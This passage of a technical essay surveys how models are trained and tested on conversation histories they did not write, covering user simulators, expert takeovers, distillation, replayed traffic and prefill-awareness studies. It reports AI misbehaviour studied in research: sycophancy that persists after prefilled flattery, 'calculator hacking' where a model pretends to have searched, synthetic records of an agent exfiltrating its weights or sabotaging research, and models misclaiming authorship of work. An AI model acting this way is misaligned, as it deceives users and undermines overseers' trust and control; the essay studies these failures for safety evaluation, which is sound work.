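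Actual simulators can be much less realistic than that. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated search users, reports a classifier that separated simulated messages from real ones with an AUC of 0.88, meaning that it ranked a pair with one message of each kind correctly 88% of the time. For two distributions at distance $\delta$, no classifier can have an AUC above $1-\tfrac12(1-\delta/2)^2$, so an AUC of 0.88 requires a distance of at least 1.02. With an error that large at every turn, the bound exceeds the maximum return however short the conversation is. The theorem shows how simulator errors can build up, but we can't use it to predict how much a particular simulator's errors will hurt performance.

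It also holds the policy fixed, while training changes the policy to score well with the simulator. If the simulator accepts a flawed document edit that a person would reject, training may lead the model to make more edits like it.

### Training with a calibrated simulator

Wang and colleagues tested both sources of mismatch with Gemma-3-4B-IT as the assistant and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the simulated user. In MATH-Chat, the user needs help with a hard mathematics problem, and the score is the percentage of correct final answers. In the document-editing task, the user gives incomplete instructions, and the score is the BLEU overlap between the final document and a reference version. The simulator receives the reference answer and instructions to reveal gradually what the user wants. Conversations last up to seven exchanges, and the assistant receives a reward only for the final result.

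One version of the assistant trained on fixed histories and another on rollouts with the ordinary simulator. A third trained on rollouts with a calibrated simulator, which the researchers had first fine-tuned to imitate the user's side of stored conversations. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs:

| Training | MATH-Chat, correct answers (%) | Document editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
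| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Rollouts, uncalibrated simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Rollouts, calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

On mathematics, both kinds of rollout did better than fixed histories. Calibration added 2.2 points, less than the spread between runs with the uncalibrated simulator. On editing, calibrated rollouts beat fixed histories by only 0.8 points, also within the spread. The clearest difference was that uncalibrated rollouts left the model 7.7 points below fixed-history training and 6.1 points below where it started. Training a model on its own histories can therefore be worse than no training if the simulated user is unrealistic enough.

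Wang and colleagues report that uncalibrated simulators accept wrong answers and give away the reference solution too early. The reward in these tasks is based on comparing the final result with the reference, so the simulator's approval alone doesn't increase it. But a model can get a higher reward by using the leaked text, and one that learned to rely on it would do badly with a user who didn't reveal the solution. The experiment doesn't establish that such reliance caused the drop in editing.

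The calibration data came from conversations in which a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in place of a person. The same model played the user in the final test and judged the mathematics answers. The calibrated simulator had thus learned to imitate the test user, although Wang and colleagues call the test independent because Qwen3-235B wasn't the training simulator. The results therefore show the benefit of training with a user that resembles the test user, which may or may not resemble a person. The fixed histories also came from conversations with Qwen3-235B, which may explain why training on them worked comparatively well for editing.

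The examples in Wang and colleagues' paper mostly show the trained model avoiding errors, although they attribute the gains from rollouts partly to better error recovery. They examined 29 mathematics problems that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right. In 62% of these, the trained model reached the answer more directly. In another 24% it read the problem correctly the first time, and in the remaining 14% it used a better algebraic strategy. In one case, the original model misread a nested square root and repeated the mistake through 14 turns of correction, while the trained model read it correctly from the start. Avoiding a mistake is at least as useful as recovering from one, but it doesn't show that the model can recover.

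The experiment used one small model and did not include a safety task. A safety version would also need a harder test of the simulator, because a simulated user who wants approval for stopping a medicine, for example, has no reference answer to work towards.

### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. In *AutoSim*, the default simulator wrote polite, fully formed messages averaging 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real searchers. Only changing the simulator's weights closed the gap between simulated and real sessions. Asking for shorter messages, or including real ones as examples, changed the simple statistics but not much else, and a classifier still separated simulated from real sessions with an AUC of at least 0.85.

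*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated and real customers. Customer service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers volunteered information early, cooperated when the agent made mistakes and never became truly frustrated. Even UserLM-8b, a simulator trained on human messages, put nearly twice as many identifiers, such as order numbers, into each message as people did.

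Neither comparison shows how training with such a user affects an assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this with people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on user messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

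Then 283 people worked on blog posts, stories or personal statements with two of the assistants side by side, for at least five turns:

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

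A developer who tested only with the role-played user would have missed the difference between the assistant trained with that simulator and the one trained with the fine-tuned user. In those tests, training with the role-played user raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, almost the same as the 88.7 of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. When the fine-tuned user supplied the test conversations, the assistant trained with the role-played user scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5.

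Suh and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned simulator with a role-played one that started from real opening messages. The difference between the two assistants grew as conversations got longer when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, as the compounding argument predicts, but stayed about the same when the role-played one did. Using a larger model for role-play brought no significant improvement, while increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 67.9% to 75.0% on a benchmark of real requests.

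The study with people was also partly off-policy. At each turn, the participant chose the better of two replies, and both assistants continued from that choice. By the fifth turn, an assistant could be responding to a history in which its competitor had written most of the replies. The win rates therefore don't measure how well either assistant does after five turns of its own replies.

None of these comparisons involved health advice or people seeking harmful help. Suh and colleagues chose writing tasks partly to keep personal information out of the study. Simulators that give up easily and stay polite would be particularly poor for safety training, because many failures occur only when a user keeps pushing. Attackers like those in MTSA and SaFeR-Steer do keep pushing, and they can be useful even if they don't sound like ordinary people, since real attackers also try whatever works. But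 they are a poor substitute for the tablet user, who isn't trying to trick anyone.

A simulator trained on old logs may also become less realistic as the assistant changes, because the people in those logs were responding to other assistants. Suh and colleagues suggest short rollouts that branch from real conversations. This gives the simulated user only a few turns to become unrealistic, but another assistant wrote most of the history. For the tablet conversation, the developer could keep the first four exchanges from a log and have the current model and the simulator generate the last two.

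### An expert who takes over

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* reverses that order. In its method, called on-policy expert corrections, the learner starts a programming task and the expert takes over within the first 30 turns. The software converts the earlier steps to the expert's format, and the expert continues until it submits a repair. The researchers keep only the runs whose repair passes all the tests, then train the learner on the expert's turns and mask the learner's own.

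The learner thus trains on histories that it started and that the expert continued better than the learner could have. Only the expert's first turn follows a history written entirely by the learner. Each later expert turn follows a history that contains more of the expert's own turns.

The researchers also measured how quickly the two kinds of history diverge. They ran learners and an expert repeatedly on ten problems and compared numerical representations of their histories. The distance between the histories fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. These learners had already trained on the expert's complete runs, so imitation hadn't prevented the divergence.

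For the 32-billion-parameter learner, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved was:

| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |
| Takeovers without masking the learner's turns | 31.8% |

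With 500 tasks, the three-point advantage of the mixed set over 3,000 expert runs amounts to 15 tasks, so it is modest evidence for takeovers. The effect of the mask is much larger. When the loss also covered the learner's turns, nearly all the improvement disappeared. Training this learner to imitate its own successful runs from start to finish made it substantially worse. Its turns were useful as context and harmful as targets, even though every run ended in success. (For a 7-billion-parameter learner, the mask made no difference.)

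A pharmacist or a stronger model could take over the tablet conversation in the same way. This expert would reply as if it had written the earlier turns, because the correction has to come from the assistant that gave the advice. Conversations have no unit tests, though, so a judge would have to check that the expert withdrew the bad advice. Like any rollout, the stored takeovers also become stale as the learner changes.

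### A teacher that grades the learner's own text

Expert takeover needs someone to write new turns. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the whole reply, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each position. *Backtracking When It Strays*, in which Wang and colleagues describe two exposure biases, sets out the difference from ordinary distillation. With $\pi_T$ as the teacher, $\pi_S$ as the student and $s$ as the text so far, the two losses are

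$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_T}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{J}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_S}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. The first loss is computed on text from the teacher, and the second on text from the student. Suppose the student has written "You can" and gives equal probability to "stop" and "ask", while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The second loss at this position is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)$, or about 0.51. Reducing this loss moves the student's probability from "stop" to "ask". This loss gives the student feedback on every token, whereas a reward model might give it one score for the whole reply.

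The first loss leaves the ordinary exposure bias in place, and the second introduces the reverse: the teacher has to evaluate text that it would not have written. If the student's text contains a serious error, the teacher can assign a low probability to the student's next word without offering a good alternative, because every continuation of a bad argument may be bad.

Wang and colleagues describe an ideal loss that avoids both problems:

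$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{ideal}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_S}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y^*\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid s^*)}\left[-\log \pi_S(y^*\mid s)\right]$$

The student learns to produce $y^*$ after its own flawed text $s$, but the teacher writes $y^*$ after a sound text $s^*$. The paper's backtracking method, MOTAB, approximates this setup. It lets the student continue as long as the teacher assigns each step a probability above a threshold, which is lower where the teacher is uncertain. When a step falls below the threshold, MOTAB looks back for the largest drop in the teacher's probability and has the teacher continue from just before it.

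Without backtracking, the teacher had to continue from the flawed text, and single-attempt accuracy on a competition mathematics test fell from 34.2% to 30.8%. The difference was only eight attempts out of 240, but scores on two other mathematics tests also fell. In a separate experiment with smaller models, MOTAB scored 33.8% on the same test and 79.0% on an easier one, about the same as an improved version of on-policy distillation (32.9% and 79.2%). Imitating the teacher's text did far worse, at 18.8% and 69.0%. Reversed exposure bias may be real, but grading the student's own text still worked well in that experiment.

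For safety training, *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher that is less likely to go along with the student's mistakes. The teacher is a copy of the original model with a direction associated with refusal added to its activations at one layer for every token. The direction comes from comparing the original model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions. This teacher refuses almost everything, including harmless requests.

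Copying such a teacher completely would ruin the model, so SafeSteer limits what the student learns from it:

1. The teacher refuses a set of harmless instructions, and the researchers find the 50 tokens whose probability the added direction raises most consistently.
2. The student writes eight replies to each of 100 harmful prompts.
3. At each position, the loss compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for those 50 tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

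Even for those tokens, matching the teacher's probabilities doesn't minimize the restricted loss. Each token contributes $p_S\ln(p_S/p_T)$, which is smallest when the student's probability $p_S$ is about 37% of the teacher's probability $p_T$. The full loss also includes the remaining tokens, so its minimum is where the two distributions match.

The share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over seven benchmarks, fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.87% to 0.91% for Qwen3-4B. The gains on Llama models were smaller. For Llama-3-8B the rate fell from 3.75% to 3.54%, while a competing method reached 2.49%. Average scores on five tests of general ability changed by less than one point for all four models. None of these twelve benchmarks measures needless refusals, the obvious risk with a teacher that refuses harmless requests.

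SafeSteer trains on single instructions, so its data are on-policy only within a reply. Li and colleagues don't test whether the effect lasts after several assistant turns. A developer could have the student hold whole conversations and apply the same loss at every turn. A teacher with a built-in push towards refusal might resist five flattering replies better than an ordinary one, but that teacher would still be wrong for the last reply in the tablet conversation, where the user needs a correction and practical advice.

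### When the model reads less than the transcript

Even a conversation the current model has just generated can become off-policy before training. Software often shortens a long history while the model is generating responses. If the training program then restores the full transcript, the model trains on a different history from the one it was given during generation. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for agents that use tools.

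Reinforcement learning usually keeps track of how far each token's probability has moved since the model generated it. If $h$ is the full history and $\phi(h)$ is the shortened version that the model read, the correct ratio is on the left and the one that a careless program computes is on the right:

$$\rho_{\text{true}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid\phi(h))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid\phi(h))}, \qquad \rho_{\text{flat}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid\phi(h))}$$

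Suppose a token in a bad reply has a probability of 0.02 after the summary but 0.01 after the full history. Before any training, the true ratio is 1 and the computed ratio is 0.5. To keep updates small, common algorithms stop lowering a token's probability once its ratio falls below about 0.8. The program would therefore treat this token's probability as already lowered and would not reduce it.

The remedy is to store the exact text the model read before each reply and train on that. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this kept the average ratio at 1.0. GRPO, a standard algorithm, trained on the full transcript instead. Its average ratio started at about 0.89 on mathematics and recovered to 0.97 after 30 steps, but on knowledge questions it started near 0.80 and reached only 0.83 after 14 steps.

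RTPO averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for GRPO, but it also changes how credit is assigned and when continuations are generated, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the matching context. Missing information probably matters more than the wrong ratio. SeeUPO, another method in the comparison, averaged about 49% on four mathematics benchmarks with shortened histories and 76% with full histories.

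The tablet conversation could have both problems. A summary such as "the user is worried about side effects, and the assistant was supportive" leaves out the advice "Skip it from tonight". A model that reads only the summary wouldn't know there was advice to retract, but a judge that reads the whole transcript would penalise it for not retracting it. If the product will summarise long conversations, training should use the same summaries, and they need to keep any advice that may need correcting.

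Long conversations are also more likely to be stale, meaning that an older version of the model wrote some or all of them. When many rollouts run at once, the short ones finish first, and the trainer may update the model on them while the long ones are still in progress. Failures that appear only after many turns are therefore in the data most likely to be stale.

Li and colleagues compared reused continuations, reweighted to correct for their age, with new ones from the current model. On three sets of search tasks, using new continuations raised the number of successes from 44 to 64 out of 403. On a fourth set of 2,096 questions that tend to need shorter searches, there were 261 successes with the reused continuations and 254 with the new ones.

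## Testing a model on histories it did not write

Whichever histories a model was trained on, it needs testing in long conversations, and the tester has to decide who writes the earlier assistant turns. If the model writes them all, the test measures how often it goes wrong on its own. To test whether the model recovers, the tester supplies a conversation that has already gone wrong. A careful model seldom produces such a conversation by itself, so recovery tests nearly always use off-policy histories.

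### Going wrong and staying wrong

The simple model of recovery used earlier shows why a developer needs both measurements. Suppose a reply is unsafe with probability $f$ after a safe reply, and the model recovers from an unsafe reply with probability $r$. In a long conversation, the chance $p$ of an unsafe reply settles where it no longer changes from turn to turn:

$$p = (1-r)\,p + f\,(1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{f}{f+r}$$

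Once the model has gone wrong, it gives $1/r$ unsafe replies in a row on average.

| Unsafe after a safe reply ($f$) | Recovers ($r$) | Unsafe replies in the long run | Average run of unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 2.2% | 1.1 |
| 2% | 10% | 16.7% | 10 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 2.0% | 10 |

The models in the top and bottom rows give about the same share of unsafe replies. But the top model's failures are mostly single replies that it corrects at the next turn, while the bottom model rarely starts to fail but then gives ten unsafe replies in a row. The tablet user would be much worse off with ten replies in favour of stopping than with one.

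### Continuing older models' conversations

Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic tested its models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Some tests used a single message, such as a request for methods from a user in crisis. Others used multi-turn scenarios and checked, among other things, whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Anthropic also had the models continue real conversations that users had held with older Claude models and shared through a feedback button. These are the percentages of appropriate responses:

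| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 56 | 78 | 86 |
| Continuing older models' conversations | 36 | 73 | 91 |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 score almost the same on single messages, but their scores differ by 30 points on the scenarios and 55 points on the continued conversations. A developer who tested only single messages would have missed nearly all of this difference.

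Anthropic calls the continuation method prefilling, although the older model's messages are inserted as complete turns. It compares the task to steering a ship that is already moving, because the model treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it. Anthropic notes that the test doesn't measure how likely Claude is to respond well from the start of a conversation.

Opus 4.5 scored higher on the continued conversations than on the scenarios, but the tests used different conversations, so the scores don't show that recovering is easier than staying on course. Part of the 91% may also come from histories with little to recover from, because the older models had handled their conversations badly only some of the time. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt used on Claude's website, so the results reflect the model's tendencies more than what a user of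 the website would see.

Results were very different in Anthropic's similar test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), where Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet all three models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1 when another Claude model had dozens of exchanges with them. These figures suggest that the newer models rarely start flattering the user but usually continue once an older model has started.

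Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which could feel excessive in testing, and it reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

The choice of conversations may matter as much. For this test, Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations and didn't select the ones with inappropriate responses. If the score was the share of all conversations in which the new model changed course, and 30% of them contained flattery that needed correcting, a model that corrected exactly those would score 30%. A higher score would mean it had also objected where nothing was wrong. Anthropic doesn't report how many conversations needed a correction, so a reader can't tell how far 10% is from the best possible score, or whether Haiku's 37% is better than Opus's 10% in every respect.

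### Selecting conversations that went wrong

Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), ran its stress test only on conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The researchers began with about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. It found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user did not.

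Anthropic built synthetic training scenarios about relationships from the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. For each scenario, the model in training wrote two responses, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written account of how Claude should behave. In the stress test, Opus 4.7 then had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas of life.

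Anthropic cautions that it can't attribute the improvement to the new scenarios, because many things change between model generations and it had no comparison model trained without those scenarios. The selection of conversations also favours newer models. If an old and a new model each flattered the user in 10% of conversations, but in different ones, a test set built from the old model's failures would contain none of the new model's, and the new model would look perfect. Real models' failures surely overlap far more, which makes the bias smaller, but a set of an old model's failures always covers that model's weaknesses better than its successor's.

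Later results for Anthropic's models are hard to compare with these. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 94% for that model and 64% for Opus 4.6 on multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic had updated the graders to check for things like referral to crisis services, so the 64% doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5, which had scored 86%. In June 2026, the card for *Claude Fable 5* reported some regressions on suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely fixed by changing the system prompt on its website.

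The newest system cards report little change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports multi-turn behaviour similar to Opus 4.8's, though Opus 5's responses were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported mental health results comparable to Opus 5's. However, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to prefills, another sign that a model's tendency to go wrong and its ability to recover can change in opposite directions.

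### Replaying ordinary traffic

A set of selected failures contains plenty of cases to study, but it can't tell a developer how often a new model will fail in use. Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI proposed production evaluations in 2025, which replay conversations from a deployed model and let another model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a successor to this method on four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. It works as follows:

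1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the current product and keeps everything up to each message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model counts the known kinds. The counts are the forecast.
4. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

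Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with results from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The comparison covered misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Where both methods applied, replaying ordinary traffic correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, which is close to chance. Developers choose such prompts for much the same reason as Anthropic chose its sycophantic conversations, so the comparison suggests, though from only 13 cases, that tests of this type poorly predict whether a problem will become more or less common.

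The forecasts did less well against a baseline that assumed rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. Williams and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that the forecasts would beat it. Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, which makes the baseline hard to beat.

The GPT-5.4 study also contains one of the more direct measurements of how much another model's histories distort a test. Let $r(X \mid Y)$ be the rate of some misbehaviour when model $X$ replies to stored histories from model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be its rate in real use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 came from GPT-5.2's histories, and its error splits into two factors:

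$$\frac{r(5.4 \mid 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \mid 5.2)}{r(5.4 \mid 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \mid 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The factor $r(5.4 \mid 5.2)/r(5.4 \mid 5.4)$ compares two sets of histories with everything else unchanged. The other factor uses GPT-5.4's own histories throughout, so any difference from 1 comes from the test environment, such as simulated tools that don't behave like the real ones.

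The environment caused the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Without the environment errors, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. That error includes the effects of changes in what users asked as well as in who wrote the assistant's turns.

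So for closely related models and ordinary conversations, a predecessor's histories are a tolerable substitute for the model's own. The result gives little evidence about unrelated models or about histories full of bad advice, which are rare in ordinary traffic. Each replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how the new model's errors would build up over later replies. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

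Much older histories from different models gave rougher forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assistant's side in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts for three GPT-5 models were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks than for the other categories. WildChat is convenient for outside researchers, who can't see a company's private logs, but it is a weak test of how long histories written by other models affect behaviour, because about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages and so at most one earlier assistant turn.

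Replays also miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

### Continuing another agent's misconduct

For failures that rare, testers have to supply the start of the conversation history. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) describes a test in which the model is given a record of serious misconduct by an AI agent, such as copying its own weights out of a company's systems or sabotaging research. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 500 of these records, and Claude Sonnet 4 sent them back for revision until they looked realistic. The researchers cut each record just before one of the agent's later acts of misconduct and had the tested model write the next step. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether that step continued the misconduct and, separately,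 whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

| Model | Did not continue the misconduct | Acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 92% | about 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 76% | about 17% |

GPT-5.2 stopped most often, in about 94% of cases. The older Claude 3 Haiku had one of the lower rates, about 58%. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the misconduct most often, in about 48% of cases, while most models did so less than 10% of the time. Release date predicted success better than size did, which could reflect better safety training in newer models.

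An agent that stops and returns to its assigned task without acknowledging the earlier actions leaves its user unaware of the copied files or altered results. A test that scores only whether the next step is acceptable would still pass it. The same failure occurs when the sixth reply about the tablet is safe but never withdraws the earlier advice.

Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later developed a similar set-up to find out whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

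### Can the model tell?

A model might also stop the misconduct because it recognises that it didn't write the history. It could then behave well in the test and still continue misconduct that it began itself. Prefill awareness is a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from assistant text that somebody inserted or edited.

To measure it without the distraction of harmful content, Wang and colleagues used trivial preferences. They asked each model questions such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters, in seven wordings, and kept only the questions that it always answered the same way. Then they inserted text in favour of the other answer in one of three places:

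- **Reasoning:** the model's thinking before its answer, cut off mid-sentence.
- **Start of the answer:** about the first 25 words of the visible reply.
- **Earlier turn:** a complete previous reply, after which the user asked for one final answer.

They then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from somewhere else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never flagged untouched text. It was least likely to detect complete earlier turns, the kind of insertion used in Anthropic's tests and the misconduct test.

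The researchers also recorded resistance, meaning that the model's final answer moved away from the inserted one. Across models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated. Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Inserted text | Detected it but went along with it | Resisted without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
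| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Resistance depended mostly on content, and every model resisted inserted text far more when it contradicted the model's usual preference than when it matched. Detection depended more on style, and for Anthropic's models it rose strongly when another model had reworded the inserted reasoning. Imitating the tested model's style can therefore make insertions harder to detect, but the model may still return to its usual answer. That isn't necessarily a problem for a recovery test, because a model with a stable preference for sound medical advice should return to it after "Skip it from tonight", regardless of who wrote those words.

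These detection rates also depend on how the tester asks. With the most helpful prompts, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning, so the 35% rate seems to understate its ability to detect them. Warning models that their text might contain insertions raised detection but also led to false alarms.

### Disowning without recognising

In the misconduct test, Wang and colleagues asked the same kind of question after the model's reply, and Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages in 88% of cases. This rate alone is not strong evidence that Opus 4.5 knew it hadn't written them, because the test had no control. A model that disowned 88% of all such records, including its own, would get the same result. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to measure how often Opus 4.5 disowned serious misconduct it had really produced, and records of that are hard to obtain.

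Models can misjudge whether they wrote earlier work. On programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied doing almost all the work it was shown, including most of its own successful work. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, claimed it as its own, and said it remembered "the whole thinking process". Gemini and GPT-5.2 both tended to claim successes more readily than failures.

The testing software can also reveal that messages were inserted. In one of the experiments, the software had added hidden tags to the end of GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them from a log. The tags didn't appear in the software's transcript viewer, but Opus 4.5, the model being tested, could see them and sometimes cited them as evidence that the messages weren't its own. On chat logs, it appeared to disown the messages 34% of the time with the tags and 10% without them. On programming tasks,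 removing the tags raised the rate by about eight points, though with only 47 transcripts that could be chance. Testers should inspect the full text they send to the model, because a reaction to stray tags can be mistaken for self-recognition.

Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of many stored conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering. When the researchers asked directly how likely it was that a particular turn had been replaced, Opus 4.6 did fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, while GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models did worse than chance. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), also describes models' ability to detect tampering as inconsistent and shallow.

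In that experiment, the model only had to notice that one turn didn't match the rest. This is slightly different from recognising its own words, because the original turns came from public datasets, not from the tested model. There is no such mismatch when a single older model has written the whole assistant side, as in Anthropic's tests.

OpenAI's evidence on whether models notice replays has a related gap. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read conversations and classify them as tests or real use. The copy labelled 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, whereas it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests. This shows that replays look like ordinary use. But GPT-5.2 had written both the replayed histories and the replies to them, so the result doesn't show whether a model would notice that a different model had written the history.

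### Harmful replies and open-weight models

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) found much less awareness in openly available models. The researchers gave ten Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 1,085 harmful requests and forced each reply to begin with words of agreement. After the model finished the reply, they asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" On average, the models answered that they had meant 25.3% of the replies in which the forced opening had changed whether they refused.

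Models also claim most of their ordinary replies, so the useful measure is the difference:

$$\Delta = P(\text{claims the reply} \mid \text{no insertion}) - P(\text{claims the reply} \mid \text{insertion})$$

Qwen3-14B had the largest difference, 74 percentage points, but still claimed 12.7% of the replies with a forced opening. For models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, the difference was small or negative.

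When Nguyen and colleagues instead asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without an insertion. Qwen3-14B would readily say that it hadn't meant a harmful reply but deny that anyone had tampered with it. It may have been judging the reply's content rather than detecting that someone else had written it. The models' explanations mostly referred to safety or to refusing such requests.

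Editing the models' weights produced a result that supports the same conclusion. SafeSteer strengthened an internal direction associated with refusal, whereas Nguyen and colleagues edited six models so that they could no longer write to that direction. The difference $\Delta$ fell to nearly zero. However, removing a random direction also reduced $\Delta$ in most cases, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way, not from removing the refusal direction specifically.

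These results contradict Opus 4.5's detection of inserted preferences less directly than they seem to. The models were different and mostly smaller, the content was harmful instead of trivial, and each model had written the rest of the reply itself, so its claim to have written the reply was partly true. But if open-weight models disown harmful text because it is harmful, Opus 4.5 may have disowned the records of misconduct for the same reason, which is one way to read the 88%.

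Training the models to answer these questions correctly improved their answers about intention but not about tampering. After this training, most of the models were also more likely to comply when an attacker wrote the opening of their reply.

### How much could awareness inflate a score?

Suppose a model notices that the history is foreign in a share $a$ of test conversations and passes a share $P$ of all of them. In the worst case for the test, it passes every conversation in which it notices. Its pass rate $u$ on the others is then at least

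$$u \ge \frac{P-a}{1-a}$$

For Opus 4.5 and its 91% on conversations about suicide and self-harm, the bound depends heavily on $a$:

| Share of histories noticed | Lowest possible pass rate when it doesn't notice |
|---|---|
| 9% (inserted earlier turns about preferences) | 90% |
| 35% (inserted reasoning about preferences) | 86% |
| 88% (records of misconduct, no control) | 25% |

None of these shares comes from the conversations in Anthropic's test. The low shares seem more plausible for that test, because older Claude models wrote its histories in a similar style and Opus 4.5 was close to chance at recognising its own turns in ordinary chats. If so, awareness can explain very little of the 91%. Awareness could explain almost all of the result in the misconduct test, but no one has measured this yet.

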